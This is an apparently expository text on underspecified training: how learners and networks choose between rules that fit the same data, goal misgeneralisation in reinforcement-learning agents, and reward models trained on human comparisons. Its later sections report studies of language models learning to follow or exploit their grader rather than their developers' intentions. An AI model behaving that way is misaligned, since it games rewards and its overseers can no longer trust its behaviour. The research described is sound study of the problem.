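Experimenters have found agreement using small artificial languages, which let them withhold the decisive evidence on purpose. In *Language learners privilege structured meaning over surface frequency* (2014), Jennifer Culbertson and David Adger taught English speakers a language in which modifiers follow the noun, using only phrases with one modifier, such as "mugs red" and "mugs these". The participants then had to order two modifiers, and the training phrases allowed both "mugs red these" and "mugs these red".

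When the noun comes first, English suggests two possible orders for its modifiers. In "these red mugs", "these" comes before "red", and copying that order gives "mugs these red". But "red" is also closer to the noun than "these" is, and keeping that arrangement gives "mugs red these". The closeness reflects how the meanings combine, since "red" describes the mugs and "these" then picks out some red mugs. Numerals come in between, as in "these two red mugs". Participants overwhelmingly preferred orders that kept these relative distances from the noun, even though copying the English sequence would have been simpler.

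The training phrases gave no evidence about the order of two modifiers, just as Korean sentences seem to give none about the position of the verb. The learners of the artificial language agreed because they shared a preference, whereas Korean children apparently have no shared preference for either grammar and split. In Yang's model, the two groups differ only in their starting values. There is evidence for the preference besides the learners' agreement, so the explanation is not circular. Across the world's languages, the most common orders put the adjective closest to the noun, then the numeral, then the demonstrative ("this" or "these").

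The source of the preference is less clear, since English has this structure. Alexander Martin and colleagues (2019) therefore taught speakers of Thai, which puts modifiers after the noun, a language that puts them before it. These learners also kept adjectives closest to the noun. But Thai has the same underlying arrangement as English, so experience with Thai could explain this result too. Martin and colleagues (2024) then studied adults who speak only Kîîtharaka, a Kenyan language that puts the demonstrative closest to the noun. Their preferences matched those of English speakers, which makes it less likely that the preference comes only from the learner's first language.

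Another replication reproduced only part of the original result. Because Culbertson and Adger had used English words, participants could have reached the preferred answer by reversing an English phrase. Martin, Abels, Adger and Culbertson (2019) prevented this by using a more realistic foreign language. English speakers still preferred the equivalent of "mug red this" to "mug this red", but after the same kind of training they showed no preference, on average, between "mugs red two" and "mugs two red". That average may hide a split like the Korean one, or the learners may have guessed.

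## Finding out what makes runs agree

Experimenters can retrain a network with one kind of sentence removed from its data, which they can't do with a child learning language. They train a set of runs, change one thing about the training, train another set, and compare the two sets' scores on the separating test. The main experiments of this kind use the question and tense tasks, with networks of about 12 to 25 million weights trained from scratch. These networks are tiny by current standards, and Qin and colleagues warn that their findings may not generalise to larger models.

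### Training data

The training set for the question task contains 50,000 questions and 50,000 sentences to copy. The questions have to fit both the hierarchical and the linear rule, but the copied sentences can be of any type. Qin and colleagues changed only the copied sentences and trained the same transformer from 50 seeds on each version of the set.

The rule that runs learned depended on the share of centre-embedded sentences among those they copied. In a centre-embedded sentence, a relative clause interrupts the main clause, as in "The newt who will sleep can confuse my yak". In a right-branching sentence, any extra clause comes at the end. The runs strongly favoured the hierarchical rule when all the copied sentences were centre-embedded, and no run learned it when none were. In both cases, every run scored 100% on the in-distribution test.

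Training on copying can affect how these networks form questions because they learn to predict every word of the text, including the sentence they are about to copy. In "The walruses who do see the newt do giggle", the last "do" agrees with "walruses", although "newt" is closer. A network that predicts each word from the one or two before it will do well on right-branching sentences but badly on this one. A network that tracks which verb belongs to which subject can handle both, and the same information lets it identify the main auxiliary when forming a question.

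Mixing the two types could make the runs disagree. Even 1% of right-branching sentences among the copies made runs noticeably less likely to learn the hierarchical rule. With 10%, some runs learned the hierarchical rule, some the linear rule, and others neither. With 99%, the runs consistently scored 0% on the separating test, so they agreed on the linear rule. Removing the last 1% of centre-embedded sentences raised accuracy to about 25%, the rate expected from guessing among four auxiliaries. The networks apparently needed to see a few centre-embedded sentences before they could apply either rule to them.

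Many runs trained on mixed data never settled. To measure this, Qin and colleagues tested each run every 2,000 steps and calculated the average change in accuracy from one test to the next:

$$\text{TV} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} |\text{Acc}_t - \text{Acc}_{t-1}|$$

This quantity, the total variation, is 0 for a run that stays at 100% and 0.6 for one that alternates between 20% and 80%. For every mixture, runs with low total variation ended at either 0% or 100%. This split was clear only after Qin and colleagues excluded the unstable runs, so it may not be visible in a histogram of all final scores.

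The tense task gave a similar result without any copying. When 5% of the training sentences were centre-embedded, most runs scored below chance on right-branching test sentences. As the share rose to 50%, most runs learned to make the verb agree with its subject in both types of sentence.

Data can also vary in how many sentence structures they contain. "My unicorn loves her rabbit" and "Your zebra eats some apples" have different words but the same grammatical tree. Qin and colleagues kept 50,000 centre-embedded copies and changed only the number of distinct trees among them:

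| Distinct trees | Behaviour of the 50 runs |
| --- | --- |
| Fewer than 5 | Stable, but without a general rule |
| 5 to 20 | Unstable, with different outcomes for different seeds |
| 50 or more | Stable, with the hierarchical rule |

Networks trained on only one tree structure chose the main auxiliary in test sentences with the same or a similar structure. Accuracy fell, to as low as about 25%, as the number of edits needed to turn a test sentence's tree into the training tree increased. The networks had memorised how to treat a structure. An experimenter who tested only familiar structures would have mistaken this for the hierarchical rule.

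The same three stages appeared when 99% of the copies were right-branching and only the structures of the remaining 1% varied. This time, however, the runs with the most varied data settled on the linear rule. More varied data therefore made the runs agree without making the intended rule more likely. The proportion of centre-embedded sentences determined which rule they agreed on.

### The training objective

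A model's objective is the quantity it is trained to improve. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) compared five objectives on five tasks, including questions in English and German, tense, and turning active sentences into passive ones. It used five training runs for each combination of objective and task.

Consider the training example "my walrus does move the dogs that do wait", followed by a full stop, a marker requesting a question, and the question itself. It has 21 tokens. Under the language-modelling objective, the loss covers all 21:

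$$\text{loss} = \ell_1 + \ell_2 + \dots + \ell_{21}$$

Each term $\ell_i$ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to token $i$ after reading the tokens before it.

Under the sequence-to-sequence objective, which McCoy and colleagues had used, only the last ten terms count, so the network learns to produce the question but not to predict the original sentence. A third objective, prefix language modelling, also counts only these ten terms but uses a single network for the input and output, as language modelling does. Of the other two objectives, one trains the network to choose the right auxiliary or verb from a list, and the other trains it to fill in blanks.

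Nearly all the networks did almost perfectly on in-distribution data, but only those trained on language modelling scored high on all five separating tests. They averaged about 75% on English questions and on tense, with some seeds at 100% and others lower. Language modelling therefore made networks much more likely to learn the hierarchical rule, but it did not make all the runs agree.

Ahuja and colleagues then trained a GRU, a recurrent network from the earlier experiments, with each objective. It learned the hierarchical rule for questions under language modelling but not under sequence-to-sequence training. The preference of GRUs without attention for the linear rule therefore depends on the objective as well as the architecture.

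One probable reason is that a network can copy a sentence it has already read word by word, without working out which verb goes with which subject. Language modelling requires the network to predict the verb before seeing it. But predicting the input isn't always necessary. With 12 layers, three of five prefix-language-modelling runs got every English question right, and on German questions and passives some versions did as well as language modelling.

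### The length of training

In earlier studies, transformers trained on these tasks had followed the linear rule. Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, suspected that training had ended too soon. Researchers usually stopped when in-distribution accuracy levelled off. Murty and colleagues instead trained for 300,000 steps, with ten seeds at each of five depths.

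At the usual stopping point, networks of the best depth averaged below 40% on the separating test for questions and below 50% on the one for tense. Further training raised the averages to around 80%, and several runs came close to 100%. Networks with very few or very many layers seldom did as well. Murty and colleagues called the delayed improvement "structural grokking", after an earlier discovery that networks can begin to generalise long after they have memorised their training examples.

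Too little training only partly explains the earlier failures. Ahuja and colleagues also trained their sequence-to-sequence transformers for 300,000 steps and found that the models still did not learn the hierarchical rule for questions. They attribute the difference between the earlier results and those of Murty and colleagues to the training objective.

How much the runs agree also depends on when they are measured. When Qin and colleagues followed individual runs on the original question data, every run scored 0% on the separating test around the time its training loss levelled off, so all the runs agreed on the linear rule. With more training, the runs began to disagree, as some scores rose towards 100% while others swung up and down.

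Ahuja and colleagues looked for the cause inside the networks by removing some of the attention heads, leaving all other weights unchanged, and testing what remained. After 15,000 steps, a full network scored 30% on the separating test, while one selection of its heads scored 100% and another scored 0%. The researchers could find the selection that followed the linear rule from about step 6,000, and the one that followed the hierarchical rule from about step 9,000, when the full network scored only 5%. Both were still present late in training. The procedure found neither in networks with random weights, so it probably did not create them.

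This suggests that a network can contain both rules and that training changes their relative influence. However, networks with a single attention head per layer generalised reasonably well, and on average the method found neither rule in them. The search for the hierarchical selection also used 100 examples from the separating test, so it requires already knowing the intended answers.

### Pretraining

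All the networks discussed so far started from random weights. Developers more often fine-tune a pretrained model, which may already favour one of the rules. In *Coloring the Blank Slate*, Mueller, Frank and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned four pretrained models on ambiguous data for questions and passives and compared them with small networks trained from scratch. To form a passive, the hierarchical rule moves the object to the front, while the linear rule moves the second noun phrase.

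The table shows how often each model followed the hierarchical rule on the separating test. T5 and BART are English models, and mT5 and mBART are their multilingual versions.

| Model | English questions | German questions | English passives | German passives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LSTM, from scratch | 11% | 33% | 5% | 44% |
| Transformer, from scratch | 7% | 5% | 4% | 7% |
| T5 | 87% | – | 100% | – |
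| mT5 | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| BART | 96% | – | 100% | – |
| mBART | 59% | 82% | 80% | 98% |

The pretrained models were also much larger, but their size alone doesn't explain the difference. When Mueller and colleagues replaced the pretrained weights with random ones, models of the same design relied mainly on the linear rule. Pretraining also outweighed the fine-tuning objective, since the pretrained models generalised hierarchically after sequence-to-sequence fine-tuning, while transformers trained from scratch with that objective had not. But the table covers only one pretraining run per pretrained model, so it can't show whether another pretraining seed would have given mBART a higher score.

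Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, measured how much pretraining it takes to create such a preference. They pretrained 12 versions of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on between one million and one billion words, with three versions for each amount of text. They also tested the public version, which they estimate was pretrained on about 30 billion words. They fine-tuned each model on 20 tasks in which a grammatical feature and a surface feature both predicted the label. For example, every sentence labelled "yes" might have a main verb ending in "-ing" and contain the word "the". At test time, the two features predicted opposite labels.

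The experiments included 3,471 fine-tuning runs, counting different learning rates and control tasks. In the control tasks, only one feature predicted the label. Most models passed these, including most of those with little pretraining, so they could use the grammatical features. But in the ambiguous tasks, every model pretrained on a billion words or fewer relied mostly on surface features. Only the 30-billion-word model regularly preferred grammar, and even it often chose the surface feature. Models therefore needed far less pretraining text to learn a grammatical feature than to prefer it.

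Warstadt and colleagues also replaced a small part of the fine-tuning data with examples that fit only the grammatical feature. The share of these examples a model needed before it began to favour grammar indicates the strength of its bias. Models trained on a billion words needed between 0.1% and 0.3%, those trained on 10 or 100 million words needed between 0.3% and 1%, and those trained on one million never fully switched. In one task, ten such examples among 10,000 were enough for the public model.

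The kind of training text matters too. According to Ahuja and colleagues, Mueller and Linzen later found that models needed orders of magnitude less text to develop a hierarchical preference when trained on speech to children than when trained on Wikipedia.

### Simplicity as an explanation

Many researchers explain these preferences by simplicity bias, a tendency of training to favour simpler rules among those that fit. The idea can apply to the order in which networks learn or to the rule they end up with. As an example of the first, Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues (2024), in *How Transformers Learn Structured Data*, trained transformers on artificial sequences generated by trees, and the networks learned relationships between nearby items before more distant ones. The two versions seem to conflict in question formation, where runs pass through the linear rule on the way to the hierarchical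 one. Simplicity could explain the early preference if the linear rule is simpler, or the final preference if the hierarchical rule is, but not both.

Ahuja and colleagues argue that the hierarchical rule is simpler once the task is to predict whole sentences rather than to pick an auxiliary. They tested this on subject–verb agreement by comparing grammars that could have produced the training sentences. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a grammar $G$ given data $D$ is

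$$p(G \mid D) \propto p(D \mid G)\,p(G).$$

The prior $p(G)$ is higher for simpler grammars. For example, each additional phrase category halves one of the prior's factors. The likelihood $p(D \mid G)$ is higher for grammars that fit the data closely and give little probability to sentences that don't occur.

They compared four grammars on a varied set of 120 sentence types and a small set of 12. A sentence type is a sequence such as "determiner, singular noun, verb". All 132 types fit both the hierarchical and the linear rule. The table gives natural logarithms, so numbers closer to zero are better. The last column for each set is the sum of the two before it.

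| Grammar | Prior, 120 types | Fit | Total | Prior, 12 types | Fit | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hierarchical | −367 | −639 | **−1006** | −169 | −34 | −203 |
| Linear | −619 | −616 | −1235 | −190 | −30 | −220 |
| List of memorised sentences | −4567 | −574 | −5141 | −281 | −30 | −311 |
| Any word can follow any other | −58 | −2297 | −2355 | −51 | −121 | **−172** |

On the varied set, the linear grammar fits slightly better, but it needs 41 categories, compared with 25 for the hierarchical grammar, and its prior is much lower. The hierarchical grammar's combined score is therefore better by 229. On the small set, a grammar with almost no structure scores best, because there is too little data for a more complex grammar's better fit to make up for its lower prior. Transformers trained on sentences from the varied set made the main verb agree with its subject almost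 100% of the time. Those trained on the small set did so about 50% of the time, which shows no preference for either rule.

The match is encouraging, but it rests on two datasets, and the margin depends on how the grammars are written. When Ahuja and colleagues used a search procedure to shorten them, the hierarchical grammar's lead on the varied set fell from 229 to 67. The calculation also counts each sentence type only once, whereas the networks trained on 50,000 sentences, or about 417 per type. Counting every sentence would increase the memorised list's advantage in fit over the hierarchical grammar from 65 to about 27,000, far more than its disadvantage of 4,200 in the prior. The list would then win, although the networks clearly did more than memorise.

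Which rule is simplest therefore depends on how a learner represents its data, as it did for "green" and "grue". The linear rule is short when stated in terms of word positions, and the hierarchical rule is short when stated in terms of clauses and subjects. The public RoBERTa usually relied on a grammatical feature rather than on whether the sentence contained *the*, although the latter looks like a very simple rule. Perhaps pretraining had made the grammatical feature equally easy to use. But saying that a model learned the rule that was simplest for it explains nothing unless someone measures simplicity before seeing which rule it learned.

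Qin and colleagues also point out that the Bayesian comparison doesn't explain why the hierarchical rule appears so late. They add that it selects only one rule per dataset, so it can't explain why runs on the same dataset end with different rules.

### What to change first

If ten runs disagree on a separating test, the easiest first step for a developer is to plot each run's score over the course of training, using saved copies of the model. The experiments above suggest different remedies for different patterns, though the remedies have mainly been tested on small networks.

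| Pattern across runs | Likely cause | First change to try |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scores still rising | Training stopped too early | Train longer |
| Scores swing up and down | Parts of the data favour different rules | Add examples that only the intended rule fits |
| Steady scores near 0% or 100% | Both rules fit, and small differences between runs decide | The same |
| Steady scores, good only on familiar structures | Memorised structures | Add more varied structures |

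If the developer can tell which answers are right, the best starting point is usually to add training examples that only the intended rule fits. Longer training, more varied data and a different objective can also make the runs agree, but possibly on the wrong rule, because none of these changes specifies the intended one. A small share of such examples may be enough. The results from RoBERTa suggest starting with 0.1% of the training set and increasing the share until new runs agree. When Ahuja and colleagues added 10,000 such examples to their 100,000 training examples, the networks generalised perfectly after a few thousand steps, and a search over 128 settings no longer found a group of heads that followed the linear rule.

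If this takes many examples, the bias towards the other rule is strong, and a different objective or pretrained model may be worth trying. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues that most methods of aligning AI systems with human intentions work by shaping the training data, so their designers need to understand how data affect what a network learns internally and how it generalises. It also considers objections that this understanding may be unnecessary or unattainable. Developers can add decisive examples without it, but they might need it to predict what a model will do in situations that no example covers.

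If runs start to agree after examples are added, that agreement needs checking with new seeds and with test items unlike those examples. Warstadt and colleagues built their training and test sentences from different templates and, where a task depended on particular words, used different words in the two sets. Otherwise, a model could pass by recognising the template.

The developer should also look for another rule that would pass the test. Ahuja and colleagues did this when their sequence-to-sequence networks scored surprisingly well on tense. The subject is always the first noun in that dataset, so "agree with the first noun" gives the right main verb every time. Two measurements supported their suspicion that the networks had learned this rule. The networks' internal computations did not become more tree-like during training, and simple classifiers could recover the grammatical categories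 of words from them only 50% of the time, compared with 99% for the language-modelling networks. For their own agreement task, they scored every verb in the sentence, and the first-noun rule gets only 33% on that test.

However, a difference in internal workings doesn't prove that two runs follow different rules. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), a study of networks that match opening and closing brackets, one seed used attention in a different layer from the others but reached comparable accuracy on distant brackets. Such a difference is a reason to test the two runs on more kinds of input.

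### Training different solutions on purpose

Repeating a run with new seeds is an inefficient way to find alternative rules if nearly all the runs learn the same one. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) instead trains several classifiers to fit the same labelled examples but give different answers on unlabelled examples from the setting where people will use the model. A person then labels a few of those examples, and the method keeps the classifier that gets them right.

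With the red squares and blue circles, the method could train one classifier for each of the four rules. Labels for one red circle and one blue square would then eliminate all but one of the rules. The work reports substantially better performance than earlier methods on highly underspecified data, but the method needs the unlabelled examples and a few labels.

The method can choose only among the rules it has found, and it finds only those that give different answers on the unlabelled examples. If those examples include no red circles, "red" and "red and square" may give the same answers on all of them. If none of the classifiers has learned the intended rule, the person will pick the best of the wrong ones, so keeping back a few labels to test the chosen classifier is worthwhile.

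Others train different solutions but combine them without asking for labels. Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, studied image classifiers that adapt to a new kind of picture, such as blurred photographs, by making their predictions more confident. They ran one existing method with five seeds. The final values of the objective, where lower means more confident, ranged only from 0.241 to 0.249, but accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. The run with the lowest value had the second-worst accuracy, so the objective could not be used to choose which run to keep.

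Their remedy is to adapt several copies of part of the network at once, push the copies apart during adaptation, and combine their predictions. This improved accuracy by about 1 to 4 percentage points over existing methods. It suits cases where nobody can supply labels. Combining predictions can cancel errors that the copies don't share, but if most copies rely on the same shortcut, the combined prediction will probably rely on it too.

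## Testing which goal a reward taught

In reinforcement learning, a model, called an agent, learns by trial and error. It acts in an environment such as a video game and receives a numerical reward when it succeeds. Training makes the actions that led to reward more likely. A reward can be as ambiguous as a set of labels. If a coin always lies at the right-hand end of a level, "get the coin" and "go right" earn the same reward, so an experimenter has to move the coin to find out which goal the agent has learned.

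### CoinRun

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) ran this test in CoinRun, a simple platform game. The agent starts at the left of the level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching the coin. It trained on 100,000 different generated levels, so it could not succeed by memorising a few routes. In all of them, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

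When the team moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which the agent keeps its skills in the new setting but earns little reward because it appears to pursue something other than what the trainers rewarded. They report that the behaviour was consistent across several seeds.

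An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it fairly often. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59% of test levels, only slightly more than the 55.5% for a baseline agent. The difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at staying alive. It did not seek out the coin, and after passing the coin it kept moving to the right.

Langosco and colleagues then trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralisation, and larger shares reduced it further. This is surprising, because an agent that always runs right and misses about 45% of the randomly placed coins would lose only about 1% of the available reward when 2% of levels have one.

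That small penalty may not always be enough. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares ordinary training on random levels with methods that favour levels where the agent's regret is high. Regret is the gap between the best possible reward on a level and the reward the agent gets. An agent with the wrong goal has high regret on levels that separate that goal from the intended one, so these methods give such levels more weight in training, even when they are rare. The methods were more robust to goal misgeneralisation in grid worlds, though they did not always find the policy that minimises maximum regret.

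Spreading the reward over a wider area can also help, but how wide it has to be depends on the environment. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that CoinRun agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level later found coins wherever they were placed. In a maze where the reward was cheese in the top right corner, Langosco and colleagues gradually enlarged the area in which the cheese could appear. The agents kept using the corner as a guide until the area was quite large, even though the cheese was no longer always there.

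### Offering a line or a gem

In another maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in random positions, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. The agent went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting those in which the red line blocked the way. It seemed to have learned to pursue the colour rather than the shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a flaw in this test. The line is often missing from the picture the agent receives, and in those cases the agent can hardly be said to choose the gem over the line. The software shrinks each picture from 512 × 512 to 64 × 64 pixels, which erased the line completely in about half of the levels but erased the gem in only about 20%.

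They therefore built a simpler maze that was always five squares by five, had no dead ends, and contained objects that stayed visible in the small picture. Training took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, which made it practical to repeat. Their first agent reached the yellow gem before the red line in 81% of test levels and took four steps on average.

In a maze containing a yellow line and an invisible object, a trained agent stepped on the invisible object about 20% of the time on its way to the line. An agent that always heads for the gem will therefore reach it first only about 80% of the time, so the 81% is as strong a preference as the test can show.

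### Why preference and capability need separate scores

The share of levels in which an agent reaches the gem first measures its preference. Ramanauskas and Şimşek measured capability by the average number of steps to either object, which was about 4 for a trained agent and 96 for one that moved at random. Neither number can be interpreted without the other:

| Gem reached first | Average steps | Interpretation |
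| --- | --- | --- |
| about 80% | about 4 | heads for the gem |
| about 20% | about 4 | heads for the line |
| about 50% | about 4 | competent, with no preference between the two |
| about 50% | about 96 | wanders until it hits something |

A single reward score would not distinguish an agent that competently pursues the wrong object from one that has stopped working. This distinction matters for safety. Langosco and colleagues argue that an incompetent agent can cause accidents, but a competent agent with the wrong goal can use its skills to bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes.

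The average number of steps is an imperfect measure. An agent that takes four steps in most levels and gets stuck in the rest could average 200, although Ramanauskas and Şimşek rarely saw this. Some agents also took only 38 steps on average to reach objects when both were invisible, so they must have had some efficient way of searching the maze that did not depend on seeing a target.

### A hundred agents and three colours of line

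Ramanauskas and Şimşek repeated the training 100 times, changing only the seed, and tested every agent on the same 1,000 levels. The seed set both the initial weights and the training mazes, so the data differed slightly between runs. But every training maze contained a yellow line and no gem, so none of them favoured colour over shape.

Most of the 100 agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line and remained competent. Several others were just as competent but had no preference. Someone who saw only this test would conclude that the training procedure reliably produces agents that follow colour.

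When a green line replaced the red one, many of the same agents now went for the line, while others still went for the gem. Most agents in both groups were fully competent. With a blue line, some agents lost much of their ability to reach either object. If these agents ignored shape, changing the line from red to green should have made no difference, since neither colour is yellow.

The explanation lies in how computers store colour. A picture consists of three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue, and yellow is red plus green with no blue. An agent can therefore find a yellow line using only the red grid or only the green one. In the green grid, a green line looks exactly like the yellow line from training, and a red line on a black background is invisible. If an agent relies on one grid and heads for whatever most resembles the training line there, its choices should be:

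| Grid the agent relies on | Red line or yellow gem | Green line or yellow gem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Red | red line | yellow gem |
| Green | yellow gem | green line |

An agent that relies on the green grid thus appears to follow colour in one test and shape in the other. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspected that the background textures, which are unevenly balanced between the colours, had made the red grid less useful. They trained 100 new agents on plain black backgrounds, and the results for red and green lines became much more alike. When these agents were offered a red line and a green line, they split roughly evenly, though many had no strong preference.

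The explanation also implies that agents preferring green lines to red ones should prefer the yellow gem to a red line. They tended to, but the first preference accounted for only 56% of the variation in the second. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the gem, an order inconsistent with the table. It may have learned something about shape as well as colour.

Another experiment fits the explanation less well. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, which shows up only in the red grid. Since the agents could use only that grid to find the line, the researchers expected them all to generalise in the same way. But when offered a yellow line and a red gem, the agents split about evenly between the two, and the researchers say they can't explain why.

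### One agent in 512

Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line on a black background. The line appears in all three grids, which gives an agent more ways to find it. They tested each agent with 11 pairs of objects, then searched the results for unusual agents.

Agent 439, named for its seed, was the only one of the 512 that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly competent. Two others had trained on a white line but did not prefer it to a yellow one, apparently because they ignored the blue grid. Another did worse than random movement when both lines were pure red, green or blue. An agent from a different batch, trained on red lines, competently pursued a blue line when the alternative was green.

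Measurement error doesn't explain agent 439's strong preference for the gem, although any search through 512 agents will turn up some oddities, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek dismiss one of theirs as a statistical artefact. With 1,000 levels per test, the margin of error on an agent's preference is about three percentage points, far too small to make an ordinary agent appear to prefer the gem strongly. How often agents like 439 arise is much less certain, since one case in 512 is compatible with a true rate as high as 1%.

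The researchers' general explanation is that the task allows many solutions and the seed determines which one an agent finds, but they did not work out how the individual outliers solved it. A developer who trains one agent is therefore quite likely to see a mistake that most runs share, such as running past the coin, but very unlikely to see what agent 439 does. The developer also needs the right test, since all 100 of the original agents took both the red-line and green-line tests, and only the green-line test showed how much they differed.

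### What a choice reveals about a goal

These experiments show which object an agent reaches, but they don't establish that it "wants" the gem, because several descriptions usually fit the same behaviour. In CoinRun, where the coin had always been beside a wall, Langosco and colleagues considered whether the agent was moving right or moving towards that wall. They made the wall permeable, and the agent went through it in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. This rules out the wall as its destination, but another test might divide "moving right" into further possibilities.

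The same agent's network had two parts, an actor that picks the moves and a critic that estimates future reward to guide the actor's training. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to it. So the actor and the critic had generalised differently within a single run, and it is unclear which one's goal would count as the agent's.

Langosco and colleagues also proposed a formal test of whether behaviour is goal-directed at all. It compares two explanations of a path $\tau$ through an environment:

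$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{device}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d).$$

The first probability averages over possible goals $R$, and the second over fixed rules $d$ that turn each observation directly into a move. The weights $\eta$ represent how plausible each goal or rule is beforehand. If the first probability is higher, the path looks goal-directed. In a small grid, the test gave a path to the wrong square a probability of over 99.9% of being goal-directed, but gave a path that mostly wandered only about 7%. Both paths were scripted, not produced by trained agents. In larger environments, the sums quickly become impossible to compute, and it is hard to say which goals are plausible beforehand.

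A simpler check is whether an agent's choices are consistent with one another. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects of various shapes and colours in mazes, some with one goal and some with two goals in succession. They tested each agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects and tried to give every object a score $s$ such that

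$$P(\text{reaches } A \text{ before } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}.$$

Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 90% of the remaining pairs. The agents never had to choose between two objects in training, so their choices could easily have been erratic. An orderly ranking makes it reasonable to say the agents have preferences, at least as a summary of behaviour, but it does not show that the network represents a goal or plans to reach it.

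Shape influenced these agents more than colour, the opposite of what the yellow gem results had seemed to show. The agents also stayed attracted to features of their first goal after training on a second. Brown and Young could predict much of an agent's behaviour from its training history alone, which suggests that most choices did not depend on the seed. However, they trained each agent with only one seed, so they could not measure the seed's effect directly or find rare agents like number 439.

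Whether going for the gem is a mistake still depends on what the designer wanted, and nothing in the training mazes expressed that.

### Language-model agents

In a maze game by Langosco and colleagues, agents earned rewards for opening chests, which required keys. After training in mazes with few keys, they kept collecting keys in mazes that had far more keys than they could use. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes similar behaviour in a language model moving through a grid. The model reliably fetched a key when it needed one to open a door, but keys also influenced its route when there was no door. This may be because it had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

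Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built a language model whose competing rules they knew in advance. They trained a small model to imitate several policies, each of which answered exam questions that carried certain labels and refused the rest. They then rewarded correct answers on only some of the labels. With two policies and five seeds, accuracy on the unrewarded label fell from 40% to an average of zero, so all five runs must have ended at zero. The questions were the same under both labels, so the models had not lost the ability to answer them.

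In that experiment one policy earned more than the other, but in a different version the rewards were closer to equal. Each question carried a year, and the three policies answered questions up to 2024, 2025 or 2026. In the initial training examples, 80% followed the 2024 policy, 15% the 2025 policy and 5% the 2026 policy. Rewarding answers to 2025 questions favours the 2025 and 2026 policies equally, but the model ended up following the 2025 policy 81% of the time. That policy had been more common than the 2026 policy in the initial examples.

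Barzdukas and colleagues prove that this should happen in a simplified model. Let $w_i$ be the share of policy $i$, $\bar r$ the average reward of the whole mixture, and $r^*$ the highest reward any policy earns. If policies $i$ and $j$ both earn $r^*$, the gradient of the average reward gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{w_i}{w_j} = (w_i - w_j)(r^* - \bar r).$$

The right-hand side is positive whenever $i$ is ahead and some worse policy remains, so an initial lead grows even though the reward does not favour it. The lead grows more slowly as the worse policies disappear, and it need not become total. If chance differences between runs put different policies ahead, the same reward could push the runs further apart. The experiment did not test this because its designers set the initial shares.

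Two important goals to tell apart in a deployed language model are doing what the developers intended and doing what the grader rewards. The grader is whatever scores the model's outputs in training, often a reward model. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) argues that an agent may learn to simulate its evaluator instead of being honest, even if every evaluation in training is correct, because both behaviours earn the same reward during training.

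Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues devised a test to separate this pair in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026). They fine-tuned two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, graders reward a certain style of code and OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite, and in the other the preferences are reversed. The difference in how often the two copies use the style shows how far the model follows the grader. When they applied the test to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during a training run, before any safety training, the difference tended to grow as reinforcement learning went on. In tests of honesty, the late version's behaviour also depended much more than the early version's on what it believed the grader rewarded.

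To check the method, they used a model that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in its grading. Its difference was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model, so the test seems to measure what it should. However, the o3 copies all came from one training run. They show that reinforcement learning can strengthen this tendency, but not how often other seeds would produce it.

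## Testing what human preference data settle in a reward model

CoinRun's designers could write its reward as a line of code. Nobody can do that for a helpful answer or a good summary, so developers ask people to compare pairs of responses and train a reward model to predict their choices. They then train a language model, called the policy, to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. If the comparisons are consistent with several ways of scoring new responses, something other than human judgement determines which one the policy learns from. Developers can test for this by training several reward models on the same comparisons and checking whether the models score new responses alike.

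### From comparisons to scores

A reward model gives each response to a prompt a number, $r$. The usual formula for turning these numbers into predictions about people's choices comes from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952:

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the model's weights to make the choices in the data as probable as possible. If three quarters of people prefer $a$ to $b$, the best-fitting lead is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1.

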